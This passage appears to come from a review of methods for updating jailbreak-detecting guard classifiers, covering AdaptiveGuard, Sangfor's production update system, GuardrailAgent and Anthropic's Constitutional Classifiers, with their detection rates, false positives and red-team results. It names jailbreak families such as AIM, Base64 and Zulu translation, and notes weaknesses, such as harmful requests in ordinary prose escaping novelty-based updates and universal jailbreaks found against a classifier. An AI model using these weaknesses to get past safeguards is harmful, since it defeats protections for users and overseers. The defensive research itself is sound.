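Here *f*(*x*) is the model's internal representation of the prompt, *μ*_c is the average representation of either the safe or the unsafe training prompts, and Σ describes how the representations normally vary. If a prompt is further from both averages than 99% of the training prompts are, AdaptiveGuard treats it as unfamiliar and trains on it. The update uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

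This measure flagged about 95% of 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and, judging from its reported precision, about 3% of ordinary prompts. The test was fairly easy. Yang and colleagues had limited the ordinary training prompts to fewer than 100 characters, so a long persona prompt would look unfamiliar because of its length alone. They had also trained the model to separate ordinary prompts from 17,176 jailbreaks in a public collection, so some of the "unknown" attacks may have resembled jailbreaks in the training data.

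Once the updates began, AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate on an attack after a median of two examples, and Llama Guard with the same updates needed a median of four. Attacks with a fixed template, such as AIM, took the fewest examples. Prompts in such a family share most of their text, so two examples contain nearly all the guard needs. Base64 and Zulu translations took longer, up to 38 examples for the slowest attack.

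Yang and colleagues tested the updated guards on harmful prompts in each new form but not on harmless ones, so a guard that had learned to block everything in Base64 or Zulu would have scored perfectly.

### What a guard forgets

Training on new attacks can make a model worse at its original task, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Yang and colleagues checked for this by retesting each guard on 954 plain prompts, 640 of them unsafe. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score stayed at about 85%, varying by no more than 0.4 points during the updates. Llama Guard finished at a median of 80%. The evidence that AdaptiveGuard forgets less is its stability, not its higher score, because it had trained on the dataset that supplied these prompts.

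Updating all of AdaptiveGuard's weights instead of using LoRA gave a median F1 of 80.0%, with perfect detection of every new attack. If the F1 score is for the unsafe class, a guard that labeled all 954 prompts unsafe would score 80.3%. The fully updated guard may therefore have learned to block nearly everything, which is a risk when every new example is an attack. The paper does not separately report the false positive rate, which would show whether this happened.

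The test also doesn't measure whether a guard forgets earlier attacks as it learns later ones. Yang and colleagues trained a single guard on all ten attacks in turn, and it caught every test prompt, but they tested each attack only after its own update, not again after the later ones.

### Adding harmless examples in the same form

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates the missing harmless examples. It updates a guard with 1.7 billion parameters that the Chinese company Sangfor runs in production. For each new jailbreak technique, staff provide a description and at least 30 examples. Language models turn these into rewriting rules and apply the rules to both harmful and harmless requests, so the guard can't separate the two by form alone. Each update uses about 4,000 generated examples, half of them harmless.

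For a new harmful topic, the system generates harmless prompts on the same subject. A guard learning to block help with gambling, for example, also trains on prompts that discourage gambling. Without these, the guard could learn to block every prompt about the subject.

Updating Sangfor's product takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. In two months, it handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. Sangfor set the standard for success itself, and the 15 threats include new topics as well as new techniques, so this isn't a detection rate for new attack families. The results do show that regular updates from a few dozen examples are practical outside a laboratory.

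Finding examples of a missing family may be harder than training a classifier on them. Ming and colleagues object that AdaptiveGuard updates only on prompts that look unusual, so a harmful request in ordinary prose might never trigger an update. Many TAP prompts could go unnoticed for this reason. Sangfor's staff instead collect new techniques from customers, internal testing, research papers and security forums.

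*GuardrailAgent* adds missed attacks to a knowledge base that its detectors use, so it doesn't need retraining. Its average detection rate reached 80% after 90 adversarial prompts. Updating a knowledge base is simpler than retraining, but Ming and colleagues argue that methods based on stored attacks generalise weakly to variants.

### Generating training data from written rules

A developer can try to cover many attack forms in advance instead of waiting for examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*, starting from a written list of harmful and harmless topics called a constitution. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers on each topic. The researchers then varied the text by translating it, paraphrasing it and applying known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination. They trained one classifier on prompts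 and another on responses.

A chat model guarded by classifiers for chemical weapons content blocked over 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and text transformations absent from the training data. Without the classifiers, the same model blocked 14%.

This is closer to a test of missing families than any of the update experiments, but the 95% figure is for the whole system. The response classifier doesn't have to recognise an unfamiliar wrapper, because it reads only the answer. It did better on the held-out attacks than on familiar ones, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that the held-out attacks made the chat model's answers look more suspicious. All the attempts also concerned ten questions about chemical weapons, so the classifiers had a much narrower subject to recognise than a general guard does.

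The harmless topics were as important as the harmful ones. In one comparison, including data generated from the harmless topics improved detection by over 40%, even though every version of the classifier also trained on a fixed pool of ordinary prompts. A classifier trained on better examples of harmless chemistry gives harmless prompts lower scores, so the developer can use a stricter threshold without blocking more of them.

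Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first version of the system. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. But this version would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so its robustness is weak evidence of how robust a usable guard could be. The later chemical-weapons version blocked much less, though its false positive rate depended heavily on the subject.

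| Harmless prompts | Blocked by the later classifiers |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% more than without classifiers |
| Chemistry questions from WildChat users | 3.4% more than without classifiers |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a test of advanced science | 26% |

These mistaken blocks barely show up in an average over all traffic, because few users ask advanced chemistry questions, but a chemist could find a quarter of their harder questions blocked. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same detection rate, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry.

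*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that reads each response together with the prompt. A low-compute classifier built on the chat model's activations checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Only part of the improvement over the old system's 0.38% comes from the new design, because the researchers' rebuilt version of the old system refused only 0.073%.

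The evidence that the successor is harder to attack is promising but limited. In about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours, testers found one serious weakness, meaning a jailbreak that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the rebuilt old system. At the old system's rate, testers would find about 3.7 on average in the new test and would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

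Attackers who adapt to a trained classifier can still get past it. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that outside experts found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of their classifier.
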